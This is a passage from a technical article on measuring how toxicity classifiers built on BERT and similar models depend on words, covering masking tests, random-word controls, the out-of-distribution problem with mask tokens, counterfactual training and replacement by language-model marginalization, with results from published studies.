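By this product, the salience list is about 24 times as important as the identity terms, although its mean drop is less than three times as large. The product is useful to a developer who wants to know which words drive most of the classifier's decisions. If a site removes someone's comment about being gay, the relevant number for that person is the drop for the word "gay", however rarely the word appears.

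### Variation between words, comments and training runs

The drops for the identity terms have a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so they vary widely from term to term. If no term has a negative average drop, the largest drop must be at least 0.31. This is because the average of the squared drops, 0.12² + 0.15² = 0.037, cannot exceed the largest drop times the mean, and 0.037 / 0.12 = 0.31. For example, ten terms with a drop of 0.04 and three with a drop of 0.39 would produce the published figures. A few identity terms could therefore affect the classifier as strongly as the average insult on the salience list, and a developer looking for bias would need all 13 drops to identify them.

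The spread between the terms could also be noise. Suppose the drop for a given term varies between comments with a standard deviation of 0.3. If 55 is the total count, each identity term occurs in about four comments, and its average drop has a standard error of 0.3 / √4 = 0.15. That is as large as the whole spread, so the terms could all have the same true drop. If 55 is the count per term, the standard error is only 0.3 / √55 ≈ 0.04, and most of the spread must be real.

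A bootstrap can measure this uncertainty without assuming a particular distribution for the drops. The developer draws 8,858 comments at random from the original 8,858, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap between two lists' drops. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the gaps form a 95% confidence interval. The developer should use each draw for both lists, so that an unusual selection of comments affects both.

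*The Divergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares masked with unmasked text in this way, using 2,000 draws and classifiers of posts about mental health. On one set of Reddit posts, F1, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, fell by 0.006 when the classifier was given only the parts of speech. The interval ran from a loss of 0.037 to a gain of 0.023, so the masking may have had no effect. On Twitter posts, the same masking lowered F1 by 0.034, with an interval from 0.017 to 0.052, so this loss is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

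Resampling comments does not show what would happen with another classifier trained on the same data. The random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples both affect the finished model, and Ebert and colleagues report results for one trained model. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, trained each of their BERT models five times with different random seeds. Their models detect dementia from transcripts of speech. The researchers masked the tokens that a salience method had marked as the strongest evidence for dementia and measured the drop in its predicted probability. These are the results for the standard BERT classifier:

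| Share of tokens masked | Mean drop | Standard deviation over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| 20% | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| 50% | 0.007 | 0.028 |

With any of these shares, the drop is smaller than its variation between training runs, so a single run could have produced a convincing drop or none. The gap of 0.12 between the PMI and salience lists is about four times these standard deviations. The dementia models also had only 213 training transcripts and 48 test transcripts, and a classifier trained on far more comments should vary less. The order of the lists would therefore probably stay the same after retraining, but this is a guess that five more training runs could settle.

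Each new run needs its own salience list because the gradients change with the model, but the PMI list and the identity terms stay the same. A developer could also mask one model's salience list in comments scored by another model. If the drops are just as large, any BERT classifier would learn these words from these comments. If the drops are smaller, the list reflects something specific to the first model.

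### Control words

A drop of 0.12 for identity terms could mean that the classifier reacts to them, or that it reacts a little to any missing word. DeYoung and colleagues found that even randomly chosen words in film reviews had a comprehensiveness of 0.058. The masking experiment has no such control. If masking random words in toxic comments led to a drop of 0.10, identity terms would have little effect beyond that of any missing word, but if it led to a drop of only 0.01, the result for identity terms would be a warning of bias.

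Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build the control into the test by comparing the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest with 50 random sets of the same size from the same text. Their main test keeps the chosen tokens and removes or replaces the rest, so it measures sufficiency, but the comparison works the same way for masking. In the tests that deleted tokens, the explanation's tokens beat fewer than half of the random sets in 18 of 56 combinations of English dataset, model, and explanation method. In many of these cases, the gradient had given high scores to function words at the start of the sentence.

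They also applied the idea to the reasoning steps that large language models write before answering. For one model on film reviews, removing the important steps gave a high comprehensiveness of 0.86, but the win rate was only 20% because removing almost any steps did similar damage.

In their BERT tests on 500 short film reviews, three of four explanation methods beat the random sets significantly in 0% of reviews, and LIME did so in 11.4%. The tests used 100 random sets, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 0.01. Basu and Chakraborty also corrected for testing many examples at once. If they applied the correction to all 500 reviews together, at least 50 reviews had to reach the smallest possible p-value before any counted as significant. The result could then only be 0% or at least 10%, so 0% is weak evidence against the explanations. A test of seed lists can avoid this problem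 by averaging over comments first and calculating one p-value per list.

Adapted to the masking experiment, the control could work as follows:

1. For each toxic comment with a seed term, count the tokens that the mask replaces.
2. Mask the same number of other tokens in that comment, chosen at random from words on none of the lists, and repeat this 50 times.
3. Subtract the probability with the seed term masked from the average probability with random tokens masked.
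4. Average the differences for each term and then over the terms.

The original probability p(x) cancels out of this calculation, which compares two versions of the comment with the same number of masks. Suppose masking "idiot" lowers a comment's probability from 0.95 to 0.30, while masking one of its other words lowers it only to 0.93 on average. The excess drop is 0.93 − 0.30 = 0.63, slightly less than the plain drop of 0.65.

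Random tokens are a weak control, since many of them are words like "the" and "of". A stronger control is a list of words that occur in about as many toxic comments as the seed terms but have low salience and a PMI near zero. On Wikipedia, "page" and "article" would be candidates. If masking "page" lowers the probability much less than masking "idiot", the frequency of "idiot" cannot explain its larger drop.

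Matching the number of words does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026) blocks a model's attention between paragraphs for selected tokens and uses several controls, including the most frequent tokens and a set of random tokens equal in number to the selected ones. Blocking these random tokens barely changed the outcome, but they took part in far fewer connections between paragraphs than the selected tokens did. Blocking random tokens that removed the same number of connections as the selected tokens changed the outcome substantially.

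The toxicity test has a similar problem with repetition. Masking every occurrence of a word puts one mask into most comments but 20 into a comment that repeats an insult 20 times. If people repeat swear words more often than identity terms, the salience list masks more text per comment. Comment length also matters, because one mask replaces a sixth of a six-word insult but a hundredth of a 100-word complaint.

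Sun and colleagues compare explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer passages. The passages contain the most tokens, so for each text the researchers extend the other explanations until all of them remove the same number. They also add a random control of the same average size. In the results that Sun reprints in a 2026 thesis, single tokens and passages always scored higher than the random control on comprehensiveness. Pairs of tokens chosen with integrated gradients mostly did not, although the method had ranked them as important.

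For seed lists, the simplest way to equalise the amount of text masked is to use only comments in which the term occurs once and to compare comments of similar length. Comments that contain words from two lists allow a closer comparison. In a comment with both "gay" and "idiot", a developer can mask each word separately, with the same starting probability, comment length and number of masks for both.

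### Spellings that escape the mask

People who expect a filter often disguise their insults. Ebert and colleagues print comments with "f*ck", "suck" with a smiley in the middle, and "penis" with many repeated letters. A mask for the normal spelling misses all of these. Comments that contain only the disguised form are left out of the test, so the count is too low. If a comment also contains the normal spelling, the disguised form remains after masking, so the drop is too small.

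The classifier reacts to such fragments. BERT splits "f*ck" into "f", "*" and "ck", and "ck" is among the highest-scoring tokens in comments with this spelling. The classifier also labelled the harmless comment "fine with me . ck" toxic, where "ck" may be the writer's initials. Swear words have many disguised forms and identity terms probably have few, so this error should mostly reduce the drops on the PMI and salience lists. The real gap between those drops and the drop for identity terms may therefore be larger than the published one.

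The result also depends on whether the program searches the text or the tokens. A search for whole words misses "fuckin", while a search for tokens finds its first half and leaves the ending in place. A search for any matching string of letters masks too much, such as the "ass" in "class" and the "lick" in "click". Ebert and colleagues do not specify which search they used, but searching for tokens fits their lists best because the salience and PMI lists consist of tokens in BERT's vocabulary. To cover disguised spellings, a developer can convert the most common ones to the normal form before running the test, or add "ck" to the list and measure its drop separately.

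## What a mask token does to a classifier's prediction

Part of a drop in probability may be the classifier's reaction to the unfamiliar mask token rather than to the loss of the word.

In the invented comment "Stop editing this page, you idiot", masking "idiot" lowers the probability of "toxic" from 0.95 to 0.30. Suppose a mask token lowers the log-odds of "toxic" by 0.5 whatever word it replaces. Without this effect, the probability would have fallen only to 0.41. The lost word would account for 0.54 of the 0.65 drop and the mask token for the other 0.11.

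Such a push matters most when the measured drop is small. It would lower a probability of 0.73 to 0.62, which is almost all of the mean drop of 0.12 that Ebert and colleagues found for identity terms. It would affect the differences between word lists less, since every list would get the same push. The mask token could also push the prediction towards "toxic" and hide part of a word's effect.

### The argument of Hase, Xie and Bansal

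In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal call an input out of distribution if it does not come from the distribution of the model's training data or, for a fine-tuned model, its fine-tuning data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues had already objected to such inputs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They argued that when a model does worse on altered inputs, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar input.

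Hase and colleagues consider this objection too weak. They concede that, for one trained model, the replacement clearly caused the drop. A model familiar with masks would be a different model, trained on different data. The 0.41 in the example above is a prediction from that hypothetical model, and the actual classifier never produces it.

Their own argument is about what people take an explanation to mean:

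1. When people read that a word was important, they expect to learn how the model has come to treat that word as evidence for or against a label.
2. An explanation meets this expectation if it depends only on what the training procedure made of the data. It fails to the extent that it depends on the random seed or on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies that the model's design gives it before it sees any data.
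3. A model has no data from which to learn how to treat out-of-distribution inputs, so the seed, the prior and the training settings have a large influence on its predictions for them.
4. Masking tests calculate importance from exactly these predictions.

The explanations therefore convey something other than what people expect, and Hase and colleagues call them "socially misaligned". The same is true of metrics such as comprehensiveness, which use the same masked inputs.

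One example is a BERT model that learns from a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word in the input always leaves a lone mask token, so the importance of any word w is f(w) − f(mask), where f is the model's prediction. The model learns f(w) from the dictionary, but it doesn't learn f(mask) there because the dictionary has no entry for the mask token.

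Two such models, trained with different seeds, might both give "awful" a 0.98 probability of being negative, while one gives the lone mask token 0.10 and the other gives it 0.70. The importance of "awful" is then 0.88 in one model and 0.28 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word. Within each model, f(mask) is the same for every word, so the ranking of the negative words doesn't change. In this extreme case, a comparison between two word lists would still be sound, and only the size of the drops would be arbitrary. In a full comment, the mask's effect on the prediction also depends on the surrounding words, so the error can differ between lists.

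The weakest step in the argument is the inference that predictions on unfamiliar inputs are arbitrary. Predictions on ordinary text also depend on the random seed, as Hase and colleagues point out, so predictions on masked text differ only in how much they depend on it. BERT also filled in a huge number of masks during pretraining. It may still treat a mask after "you" as a likely insult, in which case masking "idiot" would lower the toxicity score too little rather than too much.

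Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, think that models probably lose the ability to handle mask tokens during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a different pretraining procedure, in the usual way and then masked every token in the test texts. This removed all information except the length of each text. A model that handles mask tokens properly should still do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common label, but the fine-tuned models did worse.

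BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, was a partial exception in a separate test of whether masked texts look unfamiliar to the model. Madsen and colleagues suspect that its 7,542 training examples were too few for the model to forget the mask token completely. The toxicity dataset is about twenty times as large, so a classifier trained on it would have more opportunity to forget the token.

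### Five ways to blank a word

A mask token is only one way to blank a word. Hase and colleagues compared five methods by blanking random tokens and measuring how much accuracy fell. Since the methods remove the same amount of information, differences in accuracy should show how unfamiliar each kind of blank is to the model.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each on two tasks. In SST-2, the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They tested the models with 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens blanked.

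| Method | What happens to the word | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | The mask token takes its place | Among the two best methods |
| Attention mask | It stays in position, but the other tokens cannot draw information from it | Among the two best methods |
| Deletion | It disappears and the gap closes | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
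| Zero vector | Zeros replace its embedding | Up to 10.5 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
| Averaging | A language model proposes replacements, and the predictions for them are averaged | Often more than 10 points below the best method |

Deleting a word leaves no strange token behind, but it did worse than the attention mask, probably because it moves every later word to a new position and puts words that do not belong together side by side. This supports Ebert and colleagues' use of mask tokens over Carton and colleagues' use of deletion.

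The result for averaging is less certain. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues blanked ten random selections of tokens in each text and took the majority prediction. They used only one selection for averaging because it was too slow to repeat ten times. A majority of ten should be more accurate than one prediction, which may explain part of the gap. The tests also blanked at least 20% of the tokens, which is far more than one word in most comments.

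### Smaller drops after training on blanked text

Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on blanked texts so that blanks are no longer unusual inputs. In their counterfactual training, each batch contains every text twice with the same label, once complete and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens left. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points. On blanked texts, accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the blanking methods almost disappeared.

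The training also made the drops in removal tests smaller. These tests used the attention mask to hide words from BERT models. The table shows the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations for these models, in percentage points of probability.

| Dataset | Texts | Ordinary training | Counterfactual training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Pairs of sentences | 82.2 | 75.3 | −8% |
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | 52.4 | 45.8 | −13% |
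| MultiRC | Passages with questions | 39.8 | 28.6 | −28% |
| Evidence Inference | Articles on clinical trials | 47.6 | 34.0 | −29% |
| BoolQ | Passages with yes-or-no questions | 52.0 | 36.3 | −30% |
| FEVER | Documents with claims to check | 33.9 | 22.1 | −35% |

On BoolQ, the fall from 52.0 to 36.3 is much larger than the margin of error, which is less than 4 points for each figure. The four datasets with long texts lost a larger share than the two with short ones, perhaps because the test blanks up to half of each text, which puts many more blanks into a long document than into a sentence.

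The strangeness of the blanks may not account for all 15.7 points of the original drop on BoolQ, because the two figures come from different models. Counterfactual training teaches a model to predict the label from whatever words are left, and such a model may depend less on any particular word. Part of the change could therefore come from a real difference in how the two models use the text.

The training can also affect which explanations look best. One method in the comparison tries many random sets of words and keeps the set with the largest drop. On BoolQ, it scored slightly higher than LIME with ordinary training (55.8 versus 52.0) but lower after counterfactual training (31.6 versus 36.3). The margins of error overlap, so the reversal is not certain, but it makes sense because a random search benefits from any combination of blanks that disrupts the prediction, and blanks disrupt it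 less when the model has seen them in training.

A developer should therefore be careful about using masking both to choose words and to test them. Ebert and colleagues avoid this problem by using gradients to choose the words on their salience list.

### Equally accurate classifiers that react differently

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) tested classifiers on two datasets of toxic comments, one of them from Wikipedia. They used integrated gradients to rank the tokens in each comment by importance. Starting with the most important, they replaced tokens one at a time with the unknown-word token until the predicted label changed. The unknown-word token normally stands for text outside the model's vocabulary.

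| Data | Model | Macro F1 | Label never changed | Mean share of tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | BERT | 90.3 | 9% | 70% |
| Wikipedia | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 86% | 88% |
| Civil Comments | BERT | 83.6 | 88% | 90% |
| Civil Comments | RoBERTa | 83.0 | 94% | 95% |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, here on a scale from 0 to 100. On the Wikipedia comments, the two models classify about equally well, but the replacements affect their predictions in nearly opposite ways. The type of model cannot fully explain this difference, because BERT's labels rarely changed on the other dataset.

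The Wikipedia figures also indicate that most of BERT's label changes were from "non-toxic" to "toxic". About 91% of the comments in these data were non-toxic, and BERT's label changed for 91% of the comments in the sample. If the sample had the usual mix and BERT classified most of it correctly, toxic comments can account for only about 9 of these 91 percentage points. The label must therefore have changed from "non-toxic" to "toxic" for roughly 82% of all comments. Crothers and colleagues point out that removing words from a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic, so the unknown-word tokens themselves must have caused these changes.

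A masking test underestimates the effect of an insult if mask tokens push the classifier towards "toxic", as they did here, and overestimates it if they push the classifier towards "non-toxic". A developer can find out which way they push by masking ordinary words in harmless comments, where the probability of "toxic" should hardly change.

These results apply only partly to masking one insult in a long toxic comment. BERT was pretrained to fill in mask tokens, not unknown-word tokens, so a mask should disturb it less. Most of the comments were harmless, whereas Ebert and colleagues test toxic ones. The 9% of comments whose label never changed count as fully replaced, so the others must have lost about two thirds of their tokens on average before BERT's label changed.

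A single mask is a much smaller intervention, replacing about 1% of a typical Wikipedia comment in the sample, since the comments averaged 97 tokens. Crothers and colleagues also mapped the models' internal representations of the texts. Masking a couple of tokens had little effect on the representations of Wikipedia comments, but it moved those of film-review sentences, which averaged 12 tokens, far from those of ordinary text.

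A six-word insult is closer in length to those film-review sentences, so a developer should report the drops for short and long comments separately. The drop could be larger in short comments because the mask is strange input, or because the rest of the comment lacks evidence of toxicity.

Masking words can change a classifier's prediction by a different amount than deleting them. Crothers and colleagues tested a film-review classifier that gave the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" with unknown-word tokens lowered the probability to 71.7%, while deleting the three words lowered it only to 88.0%. Also replacing "The" and "and" with tokens brought it back up to 94.8%.

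Crothers and colleagues conclude that masking can be used to compare explanations of the same classifier, but not to compare different classifiers. If masking insults causes a drop of 0.34 in one classifier and 0.20 in another, the first does not necessarily depend more on insults. The comparison between seed lists avoids this problem because it uses only one classifier.

### Fine-tuning with masks

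Madsen and colleagues mask tokens during fine-tuning. They leave half of each batch complete and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each text of the other half. Some of these texts are only lightly masked, whereas Hase and colleagues blank at least half of the tokens in each text they alter. A classifier needs to train on lightly masked texts if the test will mask only single words.

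Madsen and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets. The resulting RoBERTa classifiers did as well on complete texts, on average, as ordinary ones, but needed about twice as many passes through the training data. Training only on masked texts worsened performance.

In both procedures, a masked copy of a toxic comment keeps the label "toxic" even if its only insult is hidden. The label is still useful because it helps the classifier learn how likely a comment is to be toxic given the words that are still visible. If 60% of the training comments resembling "Stop editing this page, you ___" are toxic, a well-trained classifier gives the masked comment a probability of 0.60. If the unmasked comment scored 0.95, the drop of 0.35 measures how much "idiot" adds to a comment that already looks hostile.

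Random masking in training is not the same as masking selected words in a test. A classifier might cope with random gaps but not with comments that have lost all of their insults. Madsen and colleagues therefore check whether the masked test texts are in distribution:

1. They run the model on masked validation texts and record how its internal values are distributed.
2. They compare the values for each masked test text with these distributions and calculate a p-value.
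3. They combine the p-values into one for the whole dataset.

A combined p-value below 0.05 is evidence that some masked texts are out of distribution, but a higher one does not prove that all of them are in distribution, because a statistical test can miss a difference. After fine-tuning with masks, the test texts passed this test in almost all cases. The exceptions include an artificial dataset that failed when every token was masked.

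These classifiers also provide a fairer test of Grad-L2, the method behind the salience list. Madsen and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens in steps and measured how much faster performance fell than when they masked random tokens. On film reviews, the advantage was 12.2 for Grad-L2 and 51.6 for leaving out one token at a time. When they ignored the sign of the leave-one-out scores, that method's advantage fell to 16.6. Grad-L2 does find words that matter, and it does worse than leave-one-out mostly because it doesn't distinguish words that support a prediction from words that count against it.

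Fine-tuning with masks creates a new classifier, so it cannot show what a classifier already running on a website does. The test results would apply to the site only if it switched to the new classifier.

### Remove-and-retrain

Hooker and colleagues use a salience method to pick the most important parts of every input, replace those parts with blanks in both the training and the test data, and train a new model on the result. The salience method is good if the new model is much less accurate than the original. The new model has seen blanks in training, so their unfamiliarity cannot explain a loss of accuracy.

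But the test measures how much information about the labels is left in the data, not what the original model uses. If "idiot" and "moron" always appear together and the original classifier relies only on "idiot", a new classifier trained with "idiot" masked everywhere can learn to rely on "moron" and be just as accurate. The test would then not detect the original classifier's dependence on "idiot". A later version of the method recalculates the salience scores after each round and masks more words, so it would eventually mask "moron" too, but it still tests newly trained models rather than the original.

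Madsen and colleagues add that the procedure takes a lot of computation and can reveal the correct label. For example, if 95% of the comments containing a word from the salience list are toxic and the developer masks only those words, 95% of the comments containing a mask will be toxic. The new classifier can learn that a mask means "toxic" and stay accurate even though the insults are gone.

Remove-and-retrain is more useful for questions about the data. For example, it could show whether a classifier can still detect toxic comments when its training and test data contain no identity terms, as long as the masks don't reveal the label.

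### Correcting the output of a finished classifier

Blanking out parts of an input can systematically shift a model's predictions, an effect that earlier researchers named missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies this effect. In one of its examples, a model correctly finds a tumor in a brain scan but changes its prediction to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the image are blacked out, even though the tumor is still visible. A developer who cannot retrain a classifier may still be able to correct its output for this bias.

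They measure the bias by blanking random parts of many inputs and comparing how often the model predicts each label:

bias = Σ q_k · log(q_k / p_k), summed over the labels k

Here p_k is the share of complete inputs that the classifier labels k, and q_k is the share of blanked inputs that it labels k. The bias is 0 if the shares stay the same. If a classifier labelled 10% of comments toxic before blanking and 30% afterwards, the bias would be 0.15.

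The correction is a linear function of the model's raw scores. Sridhar and colleagues fit it so that the corrected prediction for a blanked input matches the original prediction for the complete one. For a toxicity classifier with a single raw score z, it would take the form

z′ = a·z + b

with only two numbers to fit. In the example at the start of this section, a = 1 and b = 0.5 would cancel the push from the mask and raise the masked comment's probability from 0.30 to 0.41.

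Sridhar and colleagues tested the correction on medical images, tables of patient data and medical exam questions. For the questions, they used the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS". The correction often reduced the bias more than retraining the model did. It worked better when they fitted a separate version for each fraction of the input that was masked, which suggests that a test that masks one word at a time needs a correction fitted on inputs with one word masked.

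The method has a weakness when masks hide real evidence of toxicity. If a random mask covers the only insult in a comment, the classifier should become less confident that the comment is toxic. The measure counts this drop as bias, and the correction learns to undo it. A developer can avoid the problem by fitting the correction only on masks that replace neutral words. The correction then serves much the same purpose as the random-word controls in the previous section.

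Sridhar and colleagues also warn that a dishonest developer could exploit the problem by designing a model so that tests with blanked inputs don't reveal its use of race or gender. A small drop when identity terms are masked is therefore weak evidence of fairness if the developer had an incentive to pass the test and knew how it worked.

### Classifiers built on models without a mask token

Llama, Mistral and similar language models learn to predict the next token and have no mask token, so a toxicity classifier built on one of them needs another way to blank out words. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) covers three simple options: replacing words with a neutral token, deleting them, and hiding them with an attention mask. With Google's model Gemma, all three often produced out-of-distribution inputs. The choice of replacement also changed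 which salience methods ranked highest.

In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1-8B using an attention mask to hide up to 20% of the text. They chose masking over deletion because deletion changes the positions of the remaining tokens and requires tokenizing the text again. However, an attention mask can leave a word partly visible. If the insult is the last token and the classifier bases its prediction on that token's vector, hiding the insult from the other tokens does not remove it from its own vector. Adding a neutral token to the end of every comment would avoid this.

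Another option is to blank only part of a word. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, set randomly chosen values in each token's embedding to zero, removing more of them when the token's salience score is higher. They tested this on BERT and related models by counting how often a metric scores a real explanation above a random one. Their version of comprehensiveness did so in 53% of cases, which is still weak but better than the usual version's 39%. A partly erased embedding does not belong to any word either, and Hase and colleagues found that fully erased embeddings disturbed BERT more than mask tokens did.

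Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, apply a similar method to Llama and Mistral but erase whole embeddings at random. They rescale the salience scores so that every attribution method keeps the same expected number of words. Otherwise, a method could do better just because its scores were higher or lower on average.

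They also propose running the test in two ways, with the model either recalculating its attention weights for the altered text or keeping the weights from the original. Masking "idiot" removes the word's content, but it can also make the model pay more attention to "you" or "page". With fixed weights, the drop in the classifier's score comes mainly from the lost content. If the drop is much larger when the model recalculates its weights, the shift in attention must explain much of it.

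If the model follows instructions, a prompt could also explain that some of the text may be redacted and how the gaps are marked. Madsen and colleagues mention this only as a possibility, and a developer would still have to check that the model treats the marker as missing text, because a redaction in a comment could look like a censored swear word.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, include masks in pretraining instead. Their model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore texts in which any share of the tokens, from none to all, is masked. They can then replace a word with a mask and measure its importance by how far the output's raw score falls, without using an input unlike the pretraining data. However, BERT was also pretrained with masks, and ordinary fine-tuning can make such models lose their ability to handle them. A toxicity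 classifier based on Steerling-8B could have the same problem unless its fine-tuning data also contain masks.

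## Replacing toxic words with ordinary words instead of a mask

Replacing the toxic word with an ordinary word avoids giving the classifier an unfamiliar input. "Stop editing this page, you guys" is a normal sentence, so no strange token can distort the result. But the result now depends on the replacement, because "guys", "fool" and "moron" would each produce a different drop in the score.

### Averaging over the likeliest words

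Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, avoid choosing a single word. A language model proposes words for the gap, and they average the classifier's predictions over these words, giving likelier ones more weight:

p(x without w) = Σ P(v | rest of x) · p(x with v in place of w), summed over all words v in the vocabulary

Here w is the original word in the comment x, p is the classifier's probability and P is the language model's. Kim and colleagues obtain P by putting a mask token in the gap and running pretrained BERT. The classifier only receives texts with the gap filled.

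BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so the full sum would take that many runs of the classifier for every word tested. Kim and colleagues skip tokens with a likelihood below 0.00001 and rescale the remaining weights. This leaves 791 tokens on average, and the scores correlate at 0.9999 with those from the full sum. A cut-off of 0.001 leaves 33 tokens and still gives a correlation of 0.993.

*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) uses the same average but estimates it from 100 random draws per word. Harbecke and Alt subtract this estimate from the original probability, whereas Kim and colleagues compare the log-odds of the two.

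Harbecke and Alt use an imaginary classifier that labels every ungrammatical sentence negative to illustrate the need for realistic text. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" positive. Deleting "masterpiece" makes the prediction negative, but so does deleting any other word that the grammar requires. In a negative review, the prediction stays negative whichever words are deleted. Scores based on deletion would therefore measure the classifier's reaction to bad grammar instead of its use of the words.

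Kim and colleagues found some support for their method in film reviews. Words that people had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with marginalization and 0.175 when a padding token replaced them. The scores also depended on the language model. In their examples, fine-tuning BERT on film reviews lowered the score of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007, probably because the fine-tuned model assigned a higher likelihood to such words.

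An average can hide large differences between the replacements. For the word "forced" in "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the replacements from Harbecke and Alt's language model included "cold" and "warm". The classifier's probability of a negative review was about 1 with "cold" and 0.0007 with "warm". Harbecke and Alt therefore also compute the standard deviation of the predictions, which shows how sensitive the classifier is to the word in that position.

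### When the likeliest replacement is another insult

Suppose a language model proposes five words for the gap in "Stop editing this page, you ___". The numbers are invented.

| Word | Likelihood | Probability of "toxic" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.428 |
| moron | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.188 |
| fool | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.120 |
| people | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| guys | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

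The products add up to 0.77, so the drop from 0.95 is only 0.18. But the classifier clearly depends on the insult, because replacing it with "guys" lowers the probability by 0.85. The average drop is small because 80% of the weight is on insults, including the original word.

The effect of the original word is easy to separate. If q is its likelihood, then

drop = (1 − q) · [p(x) − average prediction for the other words]

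In the example, the other four words average 0.615, so the drop is 0.55 × 0.335 = 0.18. The drop cannot exceed 1 − q, so it is near zero for any word that the language model predicts with near certainty, even if the classifier depends heavily on that word.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) masked one word at a time and measured how often BERT's first guess was the original word.

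| Dataset | Average length in tokens | First guess is the original word | Mean likelihood of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 20 | 49% | 0.82 |
| e-SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 24 | 59% | 0.81 |
| MultiRC (passages with questions) | 299 | 65% | 0.86 |

If the likelihood is 0.81, the drop in probability cannot exceed 0.19. The problem affects important words as well as filler words such as "the". BERT's first guess was correct for 41% to 69% of the words that people had marked as important, depending on the dataset.

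None of these datasets consists of toxic comments. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia articles, where insults should be rarer than on discussion pages, so it may predict fewer insults than in the example. A model fine-tuned on toxic comments would probably predict more. A developer can check for insults among the predicted words before running the classifier.

Pham and colleagues also replaced the weights of the classifier's output layer with random ones. This should change any score that describes the classifier, but the scores for "hot" and "air" in a sentence about hot air balloons stayed near zero in all three trials. Across film reviews, 62% of the marginalization scores changed sign, compared with 71% of the scores from deleting a word. Marginalization is therefore less sensitive to the classifier than deletion is, but still quite sensitive to it.

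The limit of 1 − q applies only to differences in probability. If a comment's probability starts at 0.999 and averages 0.81 after replacement, its log-odds fall by 5.5. If it starts at 0.70 and averages 0.57, they fall by only 0.6. Using log-odds, as Kim and colleagues do, therefore helps most with comments the classifier is almost certain are toxic.

Another possible remedy is to leave the original word out of the average. In the example, this raises the drop from 0.18 to 0.34, but "moron" and "fool" still get most of the remaining weight. Pham and colleagues object that the remaining replacements can be so unlikely that the text becomes unnatural again. This problem is serious for "air" in "hot air balloons" but less so for "idiot", whose other replacements have a combined likelihood of 0.55.

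Harbecke and Alt interpret a word's score as the information that the word adds for the model, so a small score for a predictable word can be correct. If the rest of a comment already suggests an insult, the insult adds little. But a developer who wants to know whether the classifier reacts to "idiot" needs to compare the comment with text that contains no insult.

The same pattern appears in a newer version for models that generate text. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, measure how much each token in a prompt raises the probability of the model's response. Such models predict a token only from the text before it, so the researchers also take account of the text after the gap. They weight each candidate v by

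P(v | text before) · P(text after | text before and v)

and rescale the weights to add up to 1. Across eight models and seven prompts, tokens with scores near zero were mostly those that the context made predictable. Shilpika and colleagues regard this as normal. They treat frequent near-zero scores for unpredictable tokens as a sign that a model's training did not converge well.

### Removal metrics that favour the same kind of removal

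Kim and colleagues also tested their explanations by replacing the highest-ranked words with words proposed by BERT. They judged an explanation to be better if the predicted probability fell faster. Pham and colleagues suspected that this metric favoured marginalization because both use BERT's replacements. They repeated the test and added a version that deletes the words instead of replacing them.

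The table shows the average probability while up to 20% of the tokens disappear or change. Lower numbers are better.

| How the explanation method removes a word | Film reviews, metric deletes | Film reviews, metric uses BERT | Sentence pairs, metric deletes | Sentence pairs, metric uses BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input marginalization | 0.473 | 0.492 | 0.391 | 0.282 |
| Padding token | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.324 |
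| Unknown-word token | 0.446 | 0.505 | 0.374 | 0.364 |
| Deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 | 0.251 | 0.333 |

On film reviews, deletion is the best of the four methods when the metric deletes words and the worst when the metric replaces them using BERT. Marginalization goes from worst to best on both datasets. Pham and colleagues conclude that comprehensiveness has the same bias toward deletion, since it also measures the effect of deleting words.

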